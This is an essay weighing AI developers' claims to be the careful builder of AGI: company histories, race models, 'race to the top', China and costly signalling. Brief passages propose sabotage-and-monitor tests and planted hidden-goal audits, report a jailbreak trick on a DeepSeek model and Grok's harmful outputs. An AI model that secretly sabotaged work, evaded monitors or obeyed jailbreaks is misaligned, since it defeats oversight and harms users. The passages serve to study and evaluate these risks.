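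OpenAI said in 2015 that freedom from financial obligations would let it concentrate on doing good. Anthropic's founders believed instead that their company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). By the same logic, Anthropic now thinks that "developers less focused on safety" would do worse than it would, and Amodei adds authoritarian states. Anthropic also claims to be better governed. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company explains that its legal form lets directors weigh the public interest against profit, but that it didn't consider this enough and added a trust.

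Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems. He said xAI's purpose was to understand the universe, and argued that an AI that cared about this would be unlikely to wipe out people, because they are an interesting part of the universe. This isn't very reassuring, because an AI could keep people alive out of interest and still confine them, as scientists do with animals. Musk had accused OpenAI of training its AI to lie, and Google's co-founder Larry Page of not taking the danger seriously.

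Musk made much the same case for himself in court in April 2026. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied that Musk's worries about safety grew whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The article also noted that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had posted racist messages and generated explicit images of children. That record is hard to reconcile with a claim to be the careful developer, though it doesn't prove that xAI would mishandle AGI.

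Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, along with Jan Leike, who had led its research on controlling superintelligence with him. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). A month later Sutskever and two partners announced Safe Superintelligence. They said it would make nothing but a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would insulate its work from short-term commercial pressures. Without naming any company, they implied that those selling AI products to pay for research would do worse. By November 2025 Sutskever had moved closer to OpenAI's position. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually so that people could see what it was like, an argument OpenAI had used to justify its products.

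### Meta and Microsoft

Meta and Microsoft were established technology companies when they adopted superintelligence as a goal. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg promised a "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own aims. He said that competitors, whom he did not name, instead wanted to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work. Zuckerberg's concern about concentrated power is close to Altman's, though Altman might not accept that this description fits OpenAI.

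Microsoft announced its own team that November under Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder. He called its goal "humanist superintelligence" and said it would serve people, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. An outsider can learn almost nothing from this about whether Microsoft would be more careful than the others, since no developer proposes a superintelligence that works against people.

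### Sincere founders and extra competitors

On one reading of this history, the founders really did disagree about safety, and those who left had good reasons. Astral Codex Ten gives evidence that at least their fear of AI was sincere. Amodei debated the risk of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had an AI business, and later gave $10 million to safety research. These early statements are hard to explain as advertising, because the products didn't exist yet.

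But sincerity about the danger supports step 2 of the argument more than step 5. Someone can honestly believe that AI might kill everyone and still be wrong that he's the best person to build it. ABC News notes that both Musk and Altman say they wanted OpenAI to develop AGI safely for the benefit of humanity, yet each thinks the other unfit. People who leave a company know things about it that outsiders don't, so what Amodei saw at OpenAI may be good evidence against it, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic would behave better under the same pressures.

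Alternatively, each new developer may have given the existing ones another competitor to outrun. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for Musk's side that the "winner-take-all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, according to Jamaica Gleaner (2026). Musk's lawyers were paying him $5,000 an hour, but the founders' emails give his view some support.

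On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's researchers "massive counteroffers", and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that they would hire the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind". In July 2017 Sutskever listed what OpenAI would need "to be in the business of building safe AGI": the best results in the field each year, more than eight times as many processors, a much larger staff and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. He didn't list safety research, but six months later Brockman asked for more effort on safety in a plan that also called for custom chips and a massive data centre.

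Some of those involved saw that a new laboratory could do harm. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI then working at Tesla, warned Musk that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research, it might be making things worse by helping Google for free.

The two readings are compatible, and both are probably partly right. To justify starting new companies, the founders would have to show that their better practices reduced the danger more than the added competition increased it. Amodei's "Race to the Top" is an attempt to explain how that could happen. Nobody can know what would have happened without OpenAI or Anthropic, but a reader can ask whether rivals copied a newcomer's safeguards and whether they moved up their releases because of the new competition.

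### Two promises to stop

A developer that puts safety first must be prepared to give up building AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to do so under certain conditions.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI said it would "rather never build superintelligence" than do so in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its own future, and it invited every frontier developer to make the same commitment. In 2023 it had written that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable. The two positions are compatible, because the newer one concerns superintelligence and applies only if people would lose control, but the company now accepts in principle that never building superintelligence might be the best outcome.

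OpenAI gave some indication of what might trigger the pledge. It wants developers to prove that their safeguards are sufficient each time they pass a new threshold of capability, and suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity doesn't measure whether anyone can control the model. To judge that, OpenAI would look first at monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. It acknowledges that monitorability has already worsened as models have grown more capable, but the pledge doesn't state how bad it would have to get before OpenAI stopped.

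Amodei believes that people can build AI safely, and promises that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't say what would change that belief, or whether Anthropic would stop if its researchers were evenly divided.

That last case matters because the evidence is likely to be mixed. Taken literally, Amodei's promise allows Anthropic to continue until it is convinced that safe AI is impossible. Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that developers shouldn't train a system unless they can make a strong case that it will remain under human control (The Tribune, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). Doubt is therefore a reason to stop under Altman's rule but not under Amodei's. But Altman was describing how developers should behave, and OpenAI's written pledge doesn't include that requirement.

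Either company could name a result in advance, as the 2023 LessWrong post asked. OpenAI could have outside testers instruct copies of a new model to secretly sabotage their work, and promise to stop training if its monitors missed more than a stated share of the attempts. Anthropic could plant hidden goals in its strongest models, as Marks and colleagues did in a weaker one, and promise to stop if independent auditors repeatedly failed to find them. A failure would justify a pause until the methods improved. A permanent halt would require more evidence, perhaps several generations of models that failed despite a serious effort to fix the problem.

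Rivals make both promises harder to keep. Anthropic's bet assumes that powerful AI is coming regardless. If Anthropic decided that nobody could build it safely, but its competitors carried on, its leaders would be tempted to stay at the frontier and look for a solution there. OpenAI would face the same temptation. Brockman wrote in 2018 that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI wouldn't destroy the world in a race to the finish. In its charter that year, OpenAI went further and promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI. Neither of these 2018 pledges covers the harder case of a careless rival.

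OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". This is some evidence that it will stop temporarily when it sees a problem, but giving up superintelligence for good would be a far greater sacrifice.

### Seven kinds of claim

Developers give seven kinds of reasons to trust them, including a promise to stop. Evidence for one kind often doesn't support the others.

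A developer's claim to have better motives is the hardest to verify. Private documents are more useful than speeches because they weren't written to impress the public. In a journal that became evidence in Musk's lawsuit, Brockman wrote of wanting to reach $1 billion and called the non-profit mission "a lie", according to The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial*. Such passages deserve weight, but a journal can record a passing mood, and both sides in a lawsuit choose the extracts that help them. No court has exposed the private papers of Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's leaders to the same extent, so it would be unfair to conclude that theirs are less damaging.

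Outsiders can test a developer's claim to have better technical methods by experiment, or by waiting to see whether it holds up. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. More than five years later, OpenAI called making a superintelligence safe "an open research question" in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023).

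A claim to better governance depends on whether someone can overrule the company's leaders and would do so. Freedom from commercial pressure is a separate claim, because a well-governed company can still run out of money. OpenAI's experience suggests that this freedom is hard to keep. Its backers committed $1 billion in 2015, and it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman still saying in 2017 that OpenAI never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders.

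OpenAI says its non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). By March 2018, Altman was working on a way for large companies to invest, with returns capped at 50 times their investment. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, shows that the 2024 version no longer mentioned safety or freedom from the need to generate a financial return.

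A company that promises to distribute power widely may mean access to its models or control over them. It can give a billion people access and still decide alone how the models behave and who can use the strongest one. Wide access can also make misuse easier. Sutskever acknowledged this in January 2016, when he told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI. He explained that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

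Some developers also argue that a democratic country must stay ahead of an authoritarian one. OpenAI has said it wants "democratic AI" to win over "authoritarian AI", and Amodei makes a similar argument. At most, this argument supports having some company in a democracy lead. It can't show that Anthropic should lead rather than OpenAI or Google, and it supports a particular company only if democracies would lose their lead without that company.

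| Claim | Who has made it | A question the reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Better motives | Most clearly Musk and OpenAI | When the stated mission conflicted with money or personal control, which did the leaders choose? |
| Better technical methods | Anthropic, xAI, and OpenAI in 2018 | Have outsiders reproduced the company's safety results using tests that it had not seen? |
| Better governance | Anthropic and OpenAI | Can anyone overrule the chief executive, and have they ever done so? |
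| Wider distribution of power | OpenAI and Meta | Who outside the company can change a decision about its strongest model? |
| No commercial pressure | OpenAI in 2015 and Safe Superintelligence | How much must the company earn or raise to keep operating, and what has it promised investors? |
| A democratic country ahead | OpenAI and Anthropic | Would democratic countries still lead if this company stopped? |
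| Willingness to stop | OpenAI and Anthropic | Has the company named a result that would make it stop, and who decides whether that result has occurred? |

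## Does the argument justify building AGI yourself?

A careful developer may reduce the danger of AGI, but its presence also increases the danger by giving rivals a reason to hurry. Whether it should build AGI depends on which effect is larger.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pressure to hurry as a simple game. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

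A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The higher the maximum ability *μ*, the more ability matters compared with skipping precautions, because skipping them rarely changes who wins when abilities vary widely.

The game settles at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own precautions. In the simplest case, *n* teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, so they all choose the same level of precautions, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its precautions by a small *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Beating a rival is worth *se* to it, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases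 the cut only adds a risk of *ε*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The probability of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

With *μ* set at 2, the formulas for this case and two others give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
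|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. When *μ* (the importance of capability) is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent.

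More surprisingly, when all capabilities are public, the leader can take precautions only up to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so it cuts them if it sees a rival close behind. The game is unrealistic here, because the smallest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that watch each other over time and adjust their speed. Secrecy is the greater danger in that model, because a firm that can build up a lead in private has more to gain from breaking a slowdown.

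No team in *Racing to the Precipice* is more careful by nature than the others, so the game describes the pressure that a new team adds but can't be used to tell whether a careful team would make up for it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) address that question more directly in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They also find that more firms mean more speed and more risk, but that a cautious public project can improve matters under some conditions. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down as well. This supports entry by a developer that is willing to fall behind much more than entry by one that needs to lead.

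*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes, based on a published scenario, that the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent when three companies race at full speed. In the resulting model, the chance is 53 per cent with two companies and 81 per cent with four. A common rule on how much computing power companies devote to making models more capable cuts the risk to 6 per cent, but if only one company follows it, its rivals slow down only partly. These percentages are only as reliable as the starting assumption, but a common rule is likely to remain more effective than one company's restraint even if the numbers change.

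There is a little evidence for these models' assumptions about how people behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. A safe move took a player forward one step, while an unsafe move took them one and a half steps and paid more, but raised the chance of a setback at the end. Players chose unsafe moves more often after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The researchers found this only in an exploratory analysis, after their preregistered hypotheses had failed. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a careless AI developer endangers everyone.

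### When a careful entrant helps

A careful newcomer can lower the risk of catastrophe by making it more likely that a careful developer leads when AGI arrives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 10 per cent if a careful developer leads and 20 per cent if a careless one does. Without the newcomer, a careful developer has a 30 per cent chance of leading, so the total risk is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17 per cent. If the newcomer raises that chance to 60 per cent, the total risk falls to 14 per cent.

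Now suppose the newcomer also makes everyone hurry, which adds 4 percentage points to the risk whoever leads. The total risk becomes 18 per cent, and the world would have been safer without the newcomer. The added risk from hurrying breaks even at 3 points, because the newcomer raises the chance of a careful leader by 30 points and a careful leader lowers the risk by 10 points (0.3 × 10 = 3).

Nobody has measured the quantities in this calculation, including how dangerous AGI would be under each leader, how much the company changes who leads, how much sooner AGI arrives because of the company, and how much danger each lost month adds. The answer therefore depends on what people assume. Founders who believe they are careful and their rivals are not will conclude that they should build AGI, while a critic who thinks care would do little to make superintelligence safer will conclude that they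 shouldn't, because even a small speed-up would outweigh the benefit.

It also matters whom the newcomer overtakes. If Anthropic pulls ahead of Google DeepMind and the two are equally careful, the leader is no more likely to be careful than before, and Anthropic has only sped up the race.

Whether Anthropic should have been founded is a separate question from whether it should continue. If it closed tomorrow, the acceleration it has already caused would remain, and rivals would hire many of its staff and rent its computers. A person could therefore believe that founding it in 2021 was a mistake but that it should carry on now. It could also have been right to found the company but wrong to continue it, if it was useful as an example when the field was small but now mostly speeds up AI development.

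### The race to the top

Amodei's "Race to the Top" argues that a careful company can make careless ones safer, a benefit the calculation has so far left out. If rivals copied safeguards that cut their risk by 5 points, the total in the example would fall from 18 to 16 per cent, and the newcomer would again be worth having.

Amodei describes several ways a company at the frontier can spread safety practices to its competitors. It can adopt a practice and show that it still competes. Some job candidates choose the company because of the practice, and he asks them to tell the employers they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can exert similar pressure. The company also publishes its technical methods, which rivals can adopt, and its risk assessments, which help the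 public oversee the industry. Once one company has shown that a practice is workable, lawmakers can require it of every developer.

The recruiting story is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, but the evidence for it is Amodei's own recollection. Mowshowitz worries on thezvi that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other employers a false idea of what attracts people.

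Customers can also push developers towards weaker safeguards. In a reply to a critic, reprinted on thezvi, Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block legitimate biologists, and that competitors win business by advertising looser ones. Market pressure therefore favours safeguards that customers want or don't notice. A method that makes models more reliable should spread easily, but an expensive precaution against a rare catastrophe will probably spread only if the law requires it.

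Safety frameworks are the clearest example of a practice that spread. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the month 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. California later made frameworks compulsory for large developers. This is roughly what Amodei's theory predicts, but Anthropic was not the only cause. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had promoted the idea, and the British government had asked companies for their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023.

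OpenAI and Anthropic have also both weakened their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause on its own. Both companies now make their caution depend partly on what competitors do, though frameworks were supposed to resist that pressure. The order of events doesn't prove that Anthropic copied OpenAI.

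A newer practice is the embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and OpenAI soon did the same. But a rival can announce the same safeguard more easily than it can implement it. According to thezvi, the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

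Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback: "being ahead also accelerates the field". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, has listed some of the ways Anthropic tries to stay ahead, including a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up its research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business decisions that predated his call for a slower pace. They may well be ordinary for a frontier developer, but they still accelerate the field.

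Calvin also objected to an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better, and wrote in his November essay that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. If he is right, the best position for a careful company may be just behind the leader, where it would lose some influence over its rivals but stop setting the pace for them. Anthropic has not published an estimate of either effect, so an outsider can't tell why it should prefer first place, apart from the commercial reasons any company has.

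### "If I don't, someone else will"

People who worried about AI safety helped to start the race that their companies now cite as a reason to build. At OpenAI, Amodei co-led the team that developed the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), he argued that OpenAI should scale up its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. GPT-3 led researchers at other companies to ask for larger models. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google treated it as an emergency. Hao concludes that without OpenAI's example, nobody else in Silicon Valley or China would have spent so heavily on scaling so soon.

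Defenders usually reply that somebody would have done it eventually, and they are probably right. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017, and computing power was getting cheaper. But OpenAI may still have brought the race forward by several years. Amodei could answer that the extra years would have done little for safety, since he thinks researchers had nothing useful to study until models became more capable. This is his best defence against the charge, but it covers only technical research. Governments could have used those years to write laws and negotiate with each other.

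The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the more general excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his cases was a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons, arguing that someone else would otherwise take it. To show how such reasoning can go wrong, Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to anyone, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Similarly, several AI companies could together bring AGI forward by years, even if each company's contribution were too small to notice.

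Anthropic's argument is better than the scientist's excuse that taking part makes no difference, because Anthropic claims to improve the outcome. But if AGI would have arrived just as soon without Anthropic, perhaps safety frameworks would have too. A company that wants credit for its safeguards but no blame for speeding up AGI needs evidence that its rivals would have moved just as fast without adopting similar protections.

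Some ethical views forbid a company to expose billions of people to a risk of death that they haven't accepted, even to spare them a larger one. A defender could reply that anyone facing a 17 per cent risk would choose 14 per cent if asked. That would be a good answer if the company knew the figures, but it doesn't, and nobody has asked the people at risk. Existing polls give little reason to think they would agree. In a Pew survey from February 2026, cited in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly.

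Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, questioned whether the race was inevitable in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). She argued that people who feared AI had dismissed slowing it down without seriously looking for ways to do it. Societies have held back other valuable technologies, such as human cloning and some genetic engineering, for ethical or safety reasons. She also pointed out that the AI race differs from an ordinary arms race because the winner might die along with everyone else.

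People who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute this, arguing that racing adds danger, that its advocates may overestimate the value of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

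The added danger alone can change a selfish company's decision. Suppose a company values its own success at 100, a rival's at 60 and a catastrophe at 0. If it stays out, the rival doesn't hurry, the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and staying out is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54. If it joins, each company is equally likely to win, so an outcome without catastrophe is worth 80 on average, but the hurry raises the risk. Joining is worth 64 if the risk is 20 per cent, but only 48 if it is 40 per cent. The company should therefore join if the risk is below 32.5 per cent and stay out if it is higher.

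Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern in their model of two profit-seeking firms. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back together. When the risk is high, holding back is an equilibrium and racing at full speed no longer is. This is a problem for anyone who combines step 2 with step 4, because a race should be less inevitable when it is more dangerous.

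Mutual restraint is difficult because every firm has to believe in the danger and be able to see what the others are doing. Even belief may not be enough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that in a large enough market, firms race even when they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hit them anyway and they may as well try to win. On this account, a company that warns about AI while building it may be sincere, but its sincerity doesn't slow the race until a rule binds its rivals too.

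There is now some demand for such a rule. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Altman, Hassabis and Musk expressed support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Six companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that month. It provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, and Gan calculates that it would therefore not slow the race.

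So step 4 holds for one company quietly withdrawing, but much less well for governments and companies acting together.

### Safety research without building frontier models

A researcher who wants to make AI safe doesn't have to help build the most capable models. Betley and colleagues ran their insecure-code experiment on an OpenAI model without working for the company, and Apollo Research tested OpenAI's models as an outside partner. Universities can study the inner workings of models whose developers release the weights.

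Even if safety researchers need access to the most capable systems, as Anthropic argues, they don't need to own the company that trains those systems. They should have access to a model's internals and training data, which the only team that failed the auditing test by Marks and colleagues lacked. Evaluators embedded in the company could in principle have both.

Outsiders can find a fault, but they don't have the authority to change how a company trains its next model, delay a release or assign thousands of chips to an experiment. The company can also withdraw their access when their findings become inconvenient. Working inside a frontier company solves these problems only for people whose advice the company follows, and Leike's complaint on leaving OpenAI suggests that employees can't count on that.

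A careful company could also train models somewhat behind the frontier, where it would meet most of the same problems without pushing anyone to go faster. Its research would arrive later, and the company would earn less money to fund it. But if the gap to the leaders stayed small, delaying safety research by a few months might do less harm than speeding up the whole field by a few months. This option has received far less attention than building the best model and hoping to use the influence well.

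### The argument from China

Even if every American company agreed to stop, Chinese ones might continue. American concern about the misuse of advanced AI was fairly general until about 2021 or 2022, when it began to focus on China, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Anthropic, which makes the argument in detail in *2028* (2026), fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use powerful AI to automate repression at home, break into foreign computer systems and shift the military balance. It also thinks Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. American government testers who used a common trick for evading safeguards found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

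Those figures suggest that a Chinese developer in the lead would currently be worse at preventing misuse, but they don't show that it would be more likely to lose control of AGI. No country's developers have solved the problem of keeping AGI under control.

Estimates suggest that America's lead over China in AI is fairly short. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it was "at least several months", but admitted that such estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in January that Chinese models had trailed the frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The gap in hardware is much wider. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic believes that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months with tighter export controls and less copying of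 American models. The company would profit from weaker Chinese competition, so its estimate deserves an independent check.

Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment research. If Chinese developers keep up their present pace, a lead of several months is too short for that, but a lead of 12 to 24 months might be enough. A plan for the United States to widen its lead and then use the extra time for safety work is therefore coherent. It fails if American companies use that time to race each other, as they mostly have so far.

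China's pace also depends on America's. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories stay close partly through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, each new American model helps Chinese developers improve their own, and slower American progress would slow them too. They would still make some progress independently, but the United States could delay for longer than the present gap suggests and still stay ahead.

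Whether America should stay far ahead or try to cooperate is harder to settle. Anthropic expects safety talks to go best when America has a large advantage, and warns that a close race would tempt companies on both sides to release models without prudent checks. Stafford and colleagues (2022) give this some theoretical support in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which found that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But hostility isn't fixed, and trying to get far ahead may increase it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that such a race would leave less time for alignment, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

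If a single American company withdrew, the United States would probably keep most of its lead, because the company's domestic rivals are close behind. Anthropic would have to argue instead that those rivals are so careless that the lead would not be worth having.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, then his argument rests mainly on fear of China, and a treaty that both sides could verify would remove much of the case for building now. If he wouldn't, he must think that the benefits of AI justify the risk even without a race, and he should defend that view directly.

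## What makes a claim to be careful believable

A developer's leaders know how much they value safety, but outsiders can't see this, and a careless company has a strong incentive to say it is careful. Economists have studied a similar problem that employers face when judging job applicants.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement the speaker gives up nothing by making, so a careless developer can claim to be careful as easily as a careful one can. Such talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a worker, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who doesn't. If Sally would be unhappy in a job that doesn't suit her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the better-paid job regardless of her ability, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer learns nothing.

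A developer that says it is careful is usually like a job applicant who wants the better-paid job whether or not she is qualified. Regulators, recruits and customers all prefer a careful company, so every company wants to seem careful. Two developers who warn each other about a hacker attacking both are easier to believe, because neither gains by lying. Farrell and Rabin also note that some people tell the truth even when lying would pay, so cheap talk isn't necessarily false, but it does little to distinguish one developer from another.

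A costly signal is an action that a careful developer would find worth taking and a careless one would not. The idea comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In its example, each worker's output is worth either 1 or 2 to an employer who can't tell which. Education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount, *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement raises anyone's pay by 1. The less productive workers won't do it if *y*\* is above 1, and the more productive ones will if *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, even if the education teaches them nothing useful.

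The signal works only because it costs careful developers less than careless ones. Delaying a model can meet this condition even though both lose the same revenue, because a careful developer places more value on the safety gained. Suppose a delay costs a company 10 in revenue and improves its reputation by an amount worth 6. If a careful developer values the extra safety at 5, its net cost is 5, which is less than 6, so it delays. If a careless developer values the safety at only 1, its net cost is 9, so it doesn't.

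If the delay cost only 6 in revenue, both companies would delay, and if it cost 12, neither would. If instead a reputation for care became worth 10, the careless company would also delay, and outsiders could no longer tell the two apart. Looking responsible may be especially valuable shortly before a company sells shares, so a delay then is weaker evidence of care than the same delay at another time.

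In 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described four kinds of costly signal in AI. A company can make a public promise that would hurt its reputation if broken, or spend money it can't recover, for example on a testing facility. It can commit to ongoing costs, such as those of regular inspections. It can also take on an up-front cost that it may later recover, such as the cost of making its models easier to interpret.

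*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why such signals may fail when the prize is very large. The paper is about how the United States could reassure other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but two of the obstacles it describes also apply to companies. The first is that an aggressive actor may behave well only until it has enough power to stop doing so. In the delay example, a careless company would accept a net loss of 9 if looking careful now gave it a better chance of controlling something worth 1,000. The second is that the decision-makers or their aims may change after the signal.

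### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a person's mind. The new odds that a developer is careful are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a careful developer is to produce the evidence than a careless one.

Suppose a person thinks a developer is 50 per cent likely to be careful. If 95 per cent of careful developers would warn that AI is dangerous, and 90 per cent of careless ones would too, hearing the warning raises that probability to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent. If 60 per cent of careful developers would make a certain sacrifice, but only 15 per cent of careless ones would, seeing the sacrifice raises the probability from 50 per cent to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 80 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

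| What the developer does | Careful developers who would | Careless developers who would | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a warning | 95% | 90% | 51% | 21% |
| Issues no warning | 5% | 10% | 33% | 11% |
| Makes the sacrifice | 60% | 15% | 80% | 50% |
| Doesn't make it | 40% | 85% | 32% | 11% |

Two reasonable people can see a developer make the same sacrifice and still disagree about whether it is careful, because one began as a sceptic. A second sacrifice of the same kind would raise the less sceptical person's confidence from 80 to 94 per cent, but only if it were independent of the first. Publishing an essay about delaying a model, for example, would not count as a second sacrifice after the delay itself. A developer that could make such a sacrifice and declines should lose some trust.

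### Four questions to ask of any evidence

These examples suggest asking what a developer gave up to take an action, whether outsiders can verify it, whether the developer can reverse it, and whether it is relevant to catastrophic risk.

The relevant sacrifice is how much the developer gave up compared with its best alternative, minus any gain in reputation. A $10 million grant to safety researchers would be a large sacrifice for a small laboratory but a trivial one for a company that has just raised $81.3 billion.

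Verification matters because a company can claim a sacrifice it never made. It might say it held back a model for safety when the model was simply late. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, a 2023 paper on how AI developers show good intentions, calls this problem fakeability, meaning how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it is supposed to show.

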